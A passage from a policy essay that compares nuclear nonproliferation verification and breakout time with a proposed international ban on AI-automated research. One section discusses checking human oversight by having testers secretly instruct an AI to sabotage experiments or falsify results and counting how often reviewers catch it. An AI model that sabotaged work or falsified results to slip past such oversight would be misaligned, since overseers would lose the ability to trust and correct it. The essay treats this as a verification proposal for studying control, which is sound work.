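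In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's assessment a few days later, concluded that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in documentation dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider its model Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's direction.

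Including expected progress makes the policy stricter than one that waits for proof, and a legislator who worries about late tests might copy it. But expected progress is a forecast, and the company holds the best evidence for it. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its estimate, which suggests that having an outsider involved helps. Anthropic's judgment went from "not yet" to "met" in three months, while the underlying estimate changed very little. A state that enriched uranium to 19.7 percent would have no such room for interpretation.

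### The thresholds proposed in 2025

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem before most of these figures existed. Its proposals came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts from several countries, and it defined two thresholds.

A developer crosses Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". Under the definition, the agents count as automating most of the work if giving them up would hurt the developer's software research more than dismissing half its engineers and researchers. This test avoids counting lines of code, and existing figures give a rough answer. Losing half the staff reduces output by at most about half if the people dismissed are typical. Losing AI reduces it by more than half if AI more than doubles what people produce. Anthropic's median researcher claimed a fourfold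 gain in March 2026, so even if that was nearly twice the true figure, the company had probably crossed Threshold One by then. A developer could check by having some teams work without agents for a month, though it would have no reason to volunteer.

Threshold Two concerns danger more directly. AI agents cross it if they could rapidly improve, for example within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Nobody can observe this in advance, and Clymer and colleagues propose no measure for it because they cannot specify beforehand what evidence would predict a year of improvement. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

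Threshold One is fairly easy to estimate but is a poor guide to how dangerous the developer's AI is. Threshold Two describes the danger well but can't be measured until it may be too late. Uranium largely avoids this trade-off because its enrichment percentage can be measured and is also a reasonable guide to the danger.

### Whether people choose the directions

The workshop began from a red line that scientists had proposed in Beijing in 2024, under which no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This draws the line at choosing what to do, the part of research that people have kept longest. There is good reason to draw it there, because automating the last few percent of the work has the greatest effect on speed, and choosing directions will probably be part of that. By Amdahl's law, AI can speed up research at most 5 times if it does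 80 percent of the work, 20 times at 95 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. In enrichment, by contrast, the last steps take the least effort.

People's lead over AI in choosing research directions is also shrinking. Anthropic tested its models on moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model scored 64 percent in April 2026, up from 51 percent in November 2025, though the models rarely improved on human choices that were already strong.

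A company could satisfy a rule on human approval by having someone sign whatever the AI recommends. Clymer and colleagues admit that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do the detailed work may stop understanding it well enough to spot errors in what they approve. Anthropic already finds that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

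Parts of the rule could still be checked. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list the actions their AI may take without a person's consent, such as starting a training run, and survey how far AI influences major decisions. AI agents also leave more extensive logs than human researchers do, so an inspector could compare the lists with what the agents did. To check whether human reviewers catch problems, an inspector could adapt another of their proposals, in which testers secretly instruct an AI to sabotage an experiment or falsify a result and then count how often the company's oversight catches it. A law could require, say, that reviewers catch nine out of ten. This would at least measure whether people are in control, which counting code or hours cannot do. But the threshold would be a convention, like the 20 percent line for enrichment, and the test would work only if inspectors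 could invent sabotage as subtle as a real model's.

Any limit set in late 2026 would also come after the leading companies had passed the more cautious thresholds. A limit of half the code or a doubling of the pace would require Anthropic, at least, to scale back what it already does, while a higher limit would allow it to continue. Nuclear history suggests that such reversals are slow. After the United States returned to the 20 percent limit in 1978, it had to develop new fuels before foreign research reactors could give up weapon-grade uranium. In 2016, the target date for ending civilian use of that uranium worldwide was 2035.

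## Latent capability: how quickly a complying party could cross the line

A company that stayed within a limit on automation would still have what it needed to exceed that limit, just as a country that enriches uranium to 5 percent for its reactors has machines that could enrich it to 90 percent. Both have a latent capability, meaning that they could quickly make a prohibited thing but haven't made it. The usual measure is breakout time, which is the time between a party's decision to break the limit and the point when it has the prohibited thing, or enough material for it. Even if the party has obeyed the ban until then, the ban fails unless other governments discover the violation and stop it within that time.

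### Latency and hedging

Nuclear latency is a technical condition that a state can have without wanting a bomb, whereas hedging is a deliberate strategy. Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former nuclear official, defined hedging in 2002 as keeping, or appearing to keep, the option of building nuclear weapons with the country's own technology within several weeks to a few years.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, follow the political scientist Vipin Narang in distinguishing hedging, hiding and sprinting. A hedger builds technical ability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to build weapons, a hider pursues a bomb in secret, and a sprinter races for one openly. States can switch strategies. Allison and Herzog expect governments to hedge while detection is strong and to consider hiding when it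 weakens.

Inspectors cannot tell whether a state is hedging, because its plants may be identical to those of a state that only wants electricity. Allison and Herzog explain that monitoring focuses on fissile material because a weapon's final assembly can happen in small laboratories that are hard to observe.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan is the clearest case of lawful latent capability. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts the country's separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Britain held 21.7 tonnes of it and France 12.8 tonnes, left over from reprocessing contracts. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan alone amount to more than 1,200 significant quantities.

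Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium in 2025, though 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as finished fuel for the Takahama power station. At the end of the year, 3.2 kilograms of the 3.8 tonnes at the reprocessing plants were unaccounted for, less than half a significant quantity. But the plants were idle, which makes the accounts easier to balance. The IAEA again drew its broader conclusion for Japan.

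Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a bomb depend on what they include. The IAEA's conversion time for plutonium oxide, one to three weeks, assumes that everything else is ready. In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government study that estimated three to five years for a prototype warhead. About a third of Japan's domestic plutonium consists of isotopes that do not split easily, which makes a weapon harder to design. Japan's breakout time, in the narrow sense of the time needed to obtain the material, is close to zero, but building a usable weapon may take years.

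Whether Japan is hedging is disputed. Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, said in 2011 that the ability to make a warhead in a short time served as a tacit deterrent. But the plutonium stockpile also built up because Japan had its spent fuel reprocessed for a generation of plutonium-burning reactors, most of which were never built. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, it shut down most of the ordinary reactors that could have used the plutonium instead. Japan's official policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stockpile.

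### How the Iran deal bought a year

Iran is the main test of whether governments can control breakout time. An exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed in early 2006. The IAEA's Board then reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 52 months after the exposure.

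More sanctions followed, but the programme grew. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly 10,000 of them running, and the US government estimated its breakout time at two to three months. Iran's deal with six powers that July was designed to extend this to a year. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and for ten years it restricted Iran to enriching with 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, the IR-1. Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

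A rough calculation shows how the limits worked together. One significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units. If an IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550 units a year.

| Situation | Work left for one bomb | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal: 10,000 machines, ample stock at 3.67 percent | 1,930 units | 2.6 months |
| Under the deal: 5,060 machines, 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67 percent | 4,420 units | 12 months |
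| 5,060 machines, ample stock at 3.67 percent | 1,930 units | 5 months |
| 5,060 machines, ample stock at 60 percent | 130 units | 10 days |

The calculation leaves out the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment. Cutting the number of centrifuges without limiting the stock of enriched uranium would have made the breakout time five months instead of twelve. A state with enough uranium at 60 percent could produce the material for a bomb in days, even with only the centrifuges the deal allowed.

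### From one year to less than a week

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, 21 months after the first breach. It could move that fast partly because the deal had put surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them, and because Iranian engineers had kept testing better models on a small scale, as the deal allowed.

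Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week, but judged that Iran was almost certainly not building a bomb. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which the IAEA's director general said could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

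On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, as Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined in on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

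Inspections suffered too. UN News (2025) reported that Iranian lawmakers voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 deal that would restore the old UN sanctions within 30 days. In early September Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo to resume inspections. According to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the sanctions returned at the end of that month and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and halt arms deals. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that President Masoud Pezeshkian called their return "unfair, unjust, and illegal".

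In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time since 2006. Russia and China voted against, and since either can veto any measure in the Council, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called action unlikely. Iran's ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible".

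In its next report, on 13 November, the IAEA called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". Inspectors had been to the Bushehr power reactor in September, but not to any of the bombed sites. Reuters reported that the IAEA still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

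The figure of 440.9 kilograms is therefore an estimate for 13 June 2025. The IAEA cannot establish how much uranium Iran has now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency and Western governments believe that most of it survived (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). Inspectors should check such material every month, and by November they had not seen it for 17 months. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate the country's breakout time with confidence, because that requires knowing how much uranium and how many working centrifuges remain.

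The record gives some support for controlling breakout time. The limits in the Iran deal worked while the parties followed them, and the deal collapsed because a government left it, not because inspectors missed a violation. Bombing was a much faster response than sanctions and reduced Iran's capacity to enrich, but it also ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was.

### What an AI ban would leave in place

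The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would move AI chips to registered sites but leave most of them running for permitted uses. Companies would also keep the weights of their existing models, the code that trained them, records of which experiments worked, and staff who remember what was not written down. A ban that covered only research would be like telling Iran to stop enriching uranium while leaving every centrifuge installed and its 60 percent enriched uranium in storage.

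Unlike a stored centrifuge, a stored model that is good at AI research could start work on its successor on the first day of a breakout. Once it had its chips back, a party that kept such models would resume AI research at or near the speed it had reached before the ban.

Suppose a forbidden model lies *G* years ahead of what a party already has, at the pace of progress that was normal before AI did much of the research. If the party can work at *s* times that pace, the research takes

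12 × *G* / *s* months

METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 corresponds to an *s* of about 2, while the speeds of 5 and 10 are hypothetical. The table sets *G* to one year and compares the result with the 52 months between the exposure of Natanz and the first UN sanctions.

| Research speed | Time for one year of normal progress | Normal progress made in 52 months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months | 4.3 years |
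| 2 times | 6 months | 8.7 years |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 22 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 43 years |

The last column shows that if governments responded to a violation as slowly as they responded to Iran, the violator would probably have finished long before they acted. It is not a forecast, since no one expects the speed of progress to stay constant for that long. Even at twice the normal speed, a year of progress would take six months, during which the IAEA Board would normally meet about twice.

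The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diplomats of 2002 to 2006. Iran had suspended enrichment for much of that period, and governments had time to negotiate because a bomb was still years away. They might hurry if they knew they had only weeks. Governments can also agree on a quick procedure in advance, as they did with the snapback of UN sanctions, which took 30 days and which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. But if AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, 30 days would bring nearly ten months of progress. A fast procedure also doesn't guarantee a fast decision, since the European governments used snapback only six years after Iran first exceeded the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal.

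Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear programme and those that help others detect it. In their model, concealment improves smoothly because commercial demand drives much of the technology, while detection improves in bursts after crises. The Additional Protocol, for example, came six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's programme. The model is meant to structure the problem rather than predict outcomes, and its initial values are assumptions. The pattern is still worrying for AI, because a verification system reformed only after a similar crisis might face several new generations of models before the reform took effect.

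A short breakout time can also make a ban unstable even when both parties intend to keep it. In the 1980s the writer Jonathan Schell suggested that countries could abolish their nuclear weapons and deter one another by being able to rebuild them. The economist Thomas Schelling objected in 2009 that countries in such a world would have many plans for rapid rearmament, and that in a crisis each government would want to finish rearming first. The same reasoning applies to two countries that have paused AI research but could each gain a year on the other in six weeks. Each would have reason to prepare for the other's breakout, and those preparations would look like a breakout.

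### Task length as a clock

Research speed is hard to measure, so the length of task that AI can complete might make a better clock. If a ban froze models at 27 hours, where Kinniment and colleagues put the best public ones, and governments feared a model that could do tasks of *H* hours, the time to get there at one doubling every 3.6 months would be

3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(*H* / 27) months

If the line is set at tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, the trend reaches it in 9.5 months. If it is set at a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the trend reaches it in 22 months. Both leave more time than 1.2 months, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to a dangerous model. The trend also may not hold, because it reflects the work of several large companies with enormous budgets. A secret project with a fraction of the chips would probably go slower, though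 a government that broke out openly and pooled its companies' resources might not.

The starting time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the task times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the formula above, that would add or subtract 4.3 months, nearly half the estimated time to reach a month-long task.

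Doubling the length of the tasks an AI can complete is not equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that outside this range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Part of AI's early progress was therefore easy, so trends that include it should be treated with caution. This matters less for tasks longer than a day, provided the steady pattern continues there.

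*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam was testing extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, and the tasks staff give to AI at work differ from those in a test. But if the dangerous ability is doing messy research unaided, his figures suggest that breakout could take a year or two longer than the chart implies. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast, which would make the delay longer still.

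### Fewer chips, longer breakout

Supporters of a ban can reply that governments should cut the number of chips, as the 2015 deal did with centrifuges. A new model needs a training run as well as ideas, and the run takes longer with fewer chips. Research would also slow, because researchers need chips for experiments. When AI agents do the research, fewer chips also means fewer agents, so research speed might fall roughly in proportion to the chips.

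Suppose a party still needs to do research that would take a year at normal speed. Using all its chips, it can do that research ten times faster, and it then needs four months on all of them to train the forbidden model.

| Chips the party keeps | Research | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Half | 2.4 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| A quarter | 4.8 months | 16 months | 21 months |
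| A tenth | 12 months | 40 months | 52 months |

The deal let Iran enrich with about a quarter of its installed centrifuges. Cutting a party's chips to a similar fraction would lengthen breakout in this example from five months to 21, and cutting them to a tenth would give governments as much time as they took in Iran's case. Training accounts for most of the time in every row, so a party with very fast AI researchers would still have to wait for its chips to finish training.

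This is the best available answer to breakout, but it has weaknesses. The party might find a more efficient training method during the research, and a tenfold gain would cut 16 months of training to less than two. It might also have hidden chips, which is more likely if nobody knows who owns several million of them. Storing chips in a sealed warehouse is only a partial reduction, as it was with Iran's centrifuges. Destroying them would be safer, but AI companies use these chips to run the services they sell, so governments would be asking those companies to scrap most of their business. Iran accepted a comparable cut in return for relief from sanctions.

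Even without any cut, a shortage of compute for experiments might put a speed of 10 out of reach. The evidence from Anthropic counts against the strongest form of this view. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed driven mostly by extra labour rules out the tightest limits some economists had proposed, though he still thinks compute could become the constraint later. A government planning a ban can't safely count on a compute bottleneck, because it would find out whether one existed only when someone broke out.

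### Capacity that builds up during a ban

Some opponents of a long pause worry that it would make the eventual breakout faster even if everyone obeyed the rules, because companies would keep buying chips for permitted uses and ordinary software would keep improving. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year ban, there would be 32 times as many by the end, and a forbidden training run that would have taken 32 months at the start would take one month. If permitted work also made training 1.5 times as efficient each year, the combined speedup would be about 240 times.

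Lifting the ban could cause the same jump. Without a pause, people would get somewhat stronger models every few months and learn from each model's failures. After a long pause, developers could go straight to a much larger model than anyone had tested.

The worry is serious for a ban that stops research but leaves the chip supply alone, and much less so for a ban of a few months, during which little capacity could build up. A long ban could limit both the number of chips companies make and how good they are, but Article VIII covers only better designs and manufacturing methods, so companies could keep making more of the existing chips. Demand for chips might also fall if nobody could train larger models, though growing use of existing models would raise it. A jump in capability when the ban ends would be less dangerous if researchers had used the time to solve the safety problems that justified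 the ban.

Japan's plutonium shows how unused capacity can build up under a well-run system. Japan's stated principle is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and its Atomic Energy Commission asks the utilities and the national research agency to publish annual plans for using it. The plans repeatedly fell through, and tonnes of plutonium remained. That stock does not become more potent with age, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) attributed a drop of about 0.05 tonnes in its latest figure to radioactive decay. A stock of chips, however, would become more useful every time someone found a better algorithm. If a cap on chips gave a year's warning when governments agreed to it, they would have to lower it over time to keep that year.

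## Whether governments would accept inspection and punish violations

If a cap on chips had to keep falling, governments would have to make the same sacrifice again every few years, each relying on the others to do likewise. The NPT is less demanding because its parties made one set of promises, and only North Korea has left in more than half a century. The treaty's record, including its failure with North Korea, is the best evidence of what governments will accept from inspectors and how they will respond to violations.

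### The NPT's bargain and its record

Under the NPT, which governments began signing in July 1968, states renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV and a promise from every party, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The treaty recognizes only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

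The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. They could agree during the Cold War because the treaty mainly restricted other countries (the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany) and required little of either of them immediately.

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine do, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, and could do so because it protected both countries. Many other members of the treaty never wanted a bomb. Inspection did make restraint easier, since a government that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons could see that its neighbours had done the same.

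India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Indian governments have always objected that the treaty divides the world into countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not, and many members share the complaint. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear powers the treaty recognises are modernising theirs, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. In 2017 frustrated members negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

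### North Korea from 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let a safeguards agreement take effect until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990.

IAEA inspectors tested North Korea's declaration about its plutonium with swipe and waste samples. One of the isotopes in plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The results pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, and the isotopes in the waste did not match those in the plutonium North Korea had shown. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. Within a year of the first inspection, the agency knew that the declaration was false, although it could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to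 grams or kilograms.

When the IAEA demanded to see the two sites, North Korea refused and in March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. That May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The following year it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have revealed how much plutonium it had made.

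The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor and then negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for a promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT on a single day's notice, arguing that it had served the rest of the required three months in 1993. The Board reported it to the Security Council again that February. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

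North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by 2017. The UN Security Council made its sanctions much harsher, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The United States and China still object in principle to North Korea's nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump's State Visit to China*, the two governments said in 2017 that they would not accept North Korea as a nuclear weapons state, and Financial News (2026) reported that they reaffirmed denuclearization as a shared goal in May 2026.

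The inspectors did their job in North Korea, but the governments that received their findings disagreed on what to do. The IAEA can stop its technical help to a violator and ask for its material back. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto, or to governments acting alone. War would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and China feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate built on the same lines could also identify violations correctly and be unable to stop them.

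Governments have also punished selectively. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, restored the aid when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990 after that army had left. States may doubt, too, that they will be rewarded for complying. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

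### Why inspection exposes secrets

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to hold fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that they seldom do because the monitoring that assures each side of the other's compliance also shows each side things that would help it in a war. If inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also endanger the inspected state, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after 1991, in the great-power rivalries between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

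Iraq shows that a government's fear of spying by inspectors can be justified. Its government complained throughout the 1990s that UN weapons inspectors were spies. In January 1999 American officials confirmed that US agents had worked undercover on the inspection teams. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included security organisations that the inspectors had been investigating.

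IAEA safeguards mostly avoid revealing secrets, because the weight of a can of uranium is of little use to an attacker. Inspecting warheads is harder, since a detector good enough to prove that a warhead is real may also reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that would keep the measurement hidden and display only a pass or a fail. The technique looked promising, but the governments never used it.

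The trade-off gets worse in AI as inspectors come closer to the activity that a ban on automated research would forbid.

| Evidence | What it tells an inspector | What it tells a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | How much computing power is declared | Where the data centres are, and so what to sabotage |
| Power and network sensors | Whether a large training run is under way | When to expect a new model |
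| Training code | Whether the developer uses permitted methods | The methods |
| Logs of AI agents | Whether AI is doing the research | Research plans and results, including the failures |

An inspector who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium to build one, but if an inspector learns a better training algorithm, a rival with enough chips could use it that week. Anthropic withheld METR's most informative evidence for much the same reason, even though it had invited METR in.

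### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over a ban on nuclear testing depended on how much inspection governments would accept. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Khrushchev regarded inspections as an opening for espionage.

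To see how much the four extra visits mattered, suppose hypothetically that 50 tremors a year look ambiguous and inspectors visit the sites of some, chosen at random.

| Hidden tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that three visits find at least one | Chance that seven visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 percent | 14 percent |
| 10 | 50 percent | 81 percent |

Real inspectors would do better than this, because they would go to the most suspicious tremors. Still, neither number of visits would reliably catch a single test, though even three would make a long series of tests risky. The right number depended on how much cheating a government could tolerate, and Daley points out that no seismologist could have settled that. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They gave up on a complete ban, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty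 banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They later carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

By the 1990s seismologists could identify much smaller explosions than before, and in 1996 governments agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The US Senate still rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect the smallest tests, and it has never entered into force.

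The Soviet Union later dropped its refusal. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, the same number that the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. By then he wanted better relations with the West, and there was less to hide because the missiles were due to be destroyed.

### Warning instead of a limit

Daley applies this history to a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size, and undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a jointly run office would compare them with chip inventories and could ask for access when the two did not match. Both sides could keep developing AI, but each would know when the other was about to start a large run. Daley admits that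 this is weaker than an agreement to cap AI capability.

Even this could fail, because better software for analysing the records would catch more violations but also let the other side infer more about matters the agreement does not cover. Governments would then want to release less, which would bring back the uncertainty. Opponents at home could cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. In Daley's view, solving one of these problems can worsen another.

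He also writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," so both governments must prefer warning to the chance of a winning lead. That is plausible if both expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if scrambling to catch up after a surprise would do more harm than concealment could do good. A government that expects a lead to be decisive has no reason to give warning, though a government that is behind may be glad to receive it.

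His condition can be put beside the argument for a ban. A government gains from an agreement if

*W* + *d* × *L* > *p* × *A*

where *W* is the value of not being surprised, *d* is the chance of a disaster that the agreement would prevent, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, *p* is the chance that racing ahead brings a lasting advantage, and *A* is what that advantage is worth. Nobody knows these numbers. As an illustration, let *W* be 1, *A* be 20 and *L* be 100. A government that puts *p* below 5 percent should sign for the sake of the warning alone. At 10 percent it should sign if it believes the agreement removes more than a 1 percent chance of disaster, and at 50 percent it would need to believe in more than 9 percent.

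Much of the disagreement about whether governments would accept a ban is about *p* and *d*. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, in effect puts *d* close to 1. It argues that a government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, because building superintelligence would kill its own leaders too. It adds that even North Korea, which broke international law to get the bomb, has never used it. The reasoning is sound if governments believe that superintelligence would kill them, and the page concedes that some may not. The North Korean example is weaker support, because North Korea did build the bomb, and superintelligence is supposed to be fatal once it is built.

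If AI can speed up its own development, deciding whether to stop becomes harder. A lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, which gives the leader more to lose by stopping, but there is also less time to notice a dangerous model. A government can accept every fact in the case for a ban and still conclude that it should develop self-improving AI first.

### Who would give up what

Under the NPT, the countries without nuclear weapons made the immediate sacrifice. A ban on automated AI research would at first bind hardly anyone outside the United States and China, so those two countries would have to restrain themselves before restraining others, which neither superpower did when the NPT was signed in 1968.

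The leading AI states could more easily agree to restrain third countries than themselves, and they have real power to do so because so few companies make advanced chips. But a coalition that kept automated research for itself and denied it to everyone else would revive, in a sharper form, the complaint that the NPT lets some states keep weapons it forbids to others. Other governments would presumably ask for access to good models at a fair price, some say in the inspections, and a date by which the leaders would accept the same rules. The history of the NPT suggests that they should get the date in writing, because the states without nuclear weapons lost much of their leverage over disarmament when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

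Scher, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, names two more differences from the nuclear case. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI, and the expected gains from AI are much larger than those from anything governments have banned before. He compares the market for CFCs, chemicals that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out to protect the ozone layer, with the American chipmaker Nvidia. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion, and Nvidia was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company's shares exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large.

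In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that IAEA inspectors would pass their nuclear industries' secrets to competitors, while American firms escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, although the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require it, and Britain made a similar offer. A country leading in AI can likewise make inspection more acceptable to others by submitting its own companies first. This would do little harm to its security if the terms protect commercial designs.

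Punishing the United States or China, the two leaders in AI, would be much harder than punishing a smaller country, because both can veto action in the Security Council. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that signatories might have to use military force and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If either leader broke the agreement, the realistic penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. That threat can deter a government that values the agreement, but only if the breach is discovered before the violator has won the race.

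Opinions differ on whether the United States and China could hold a coalition together. A Fudan University commentary (2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in the DigiChina forum at Stanford, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would deliver. By July, after meetings of the G7 in France and of all UN members in Geneva, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concluded that the two countries were moving further apart.

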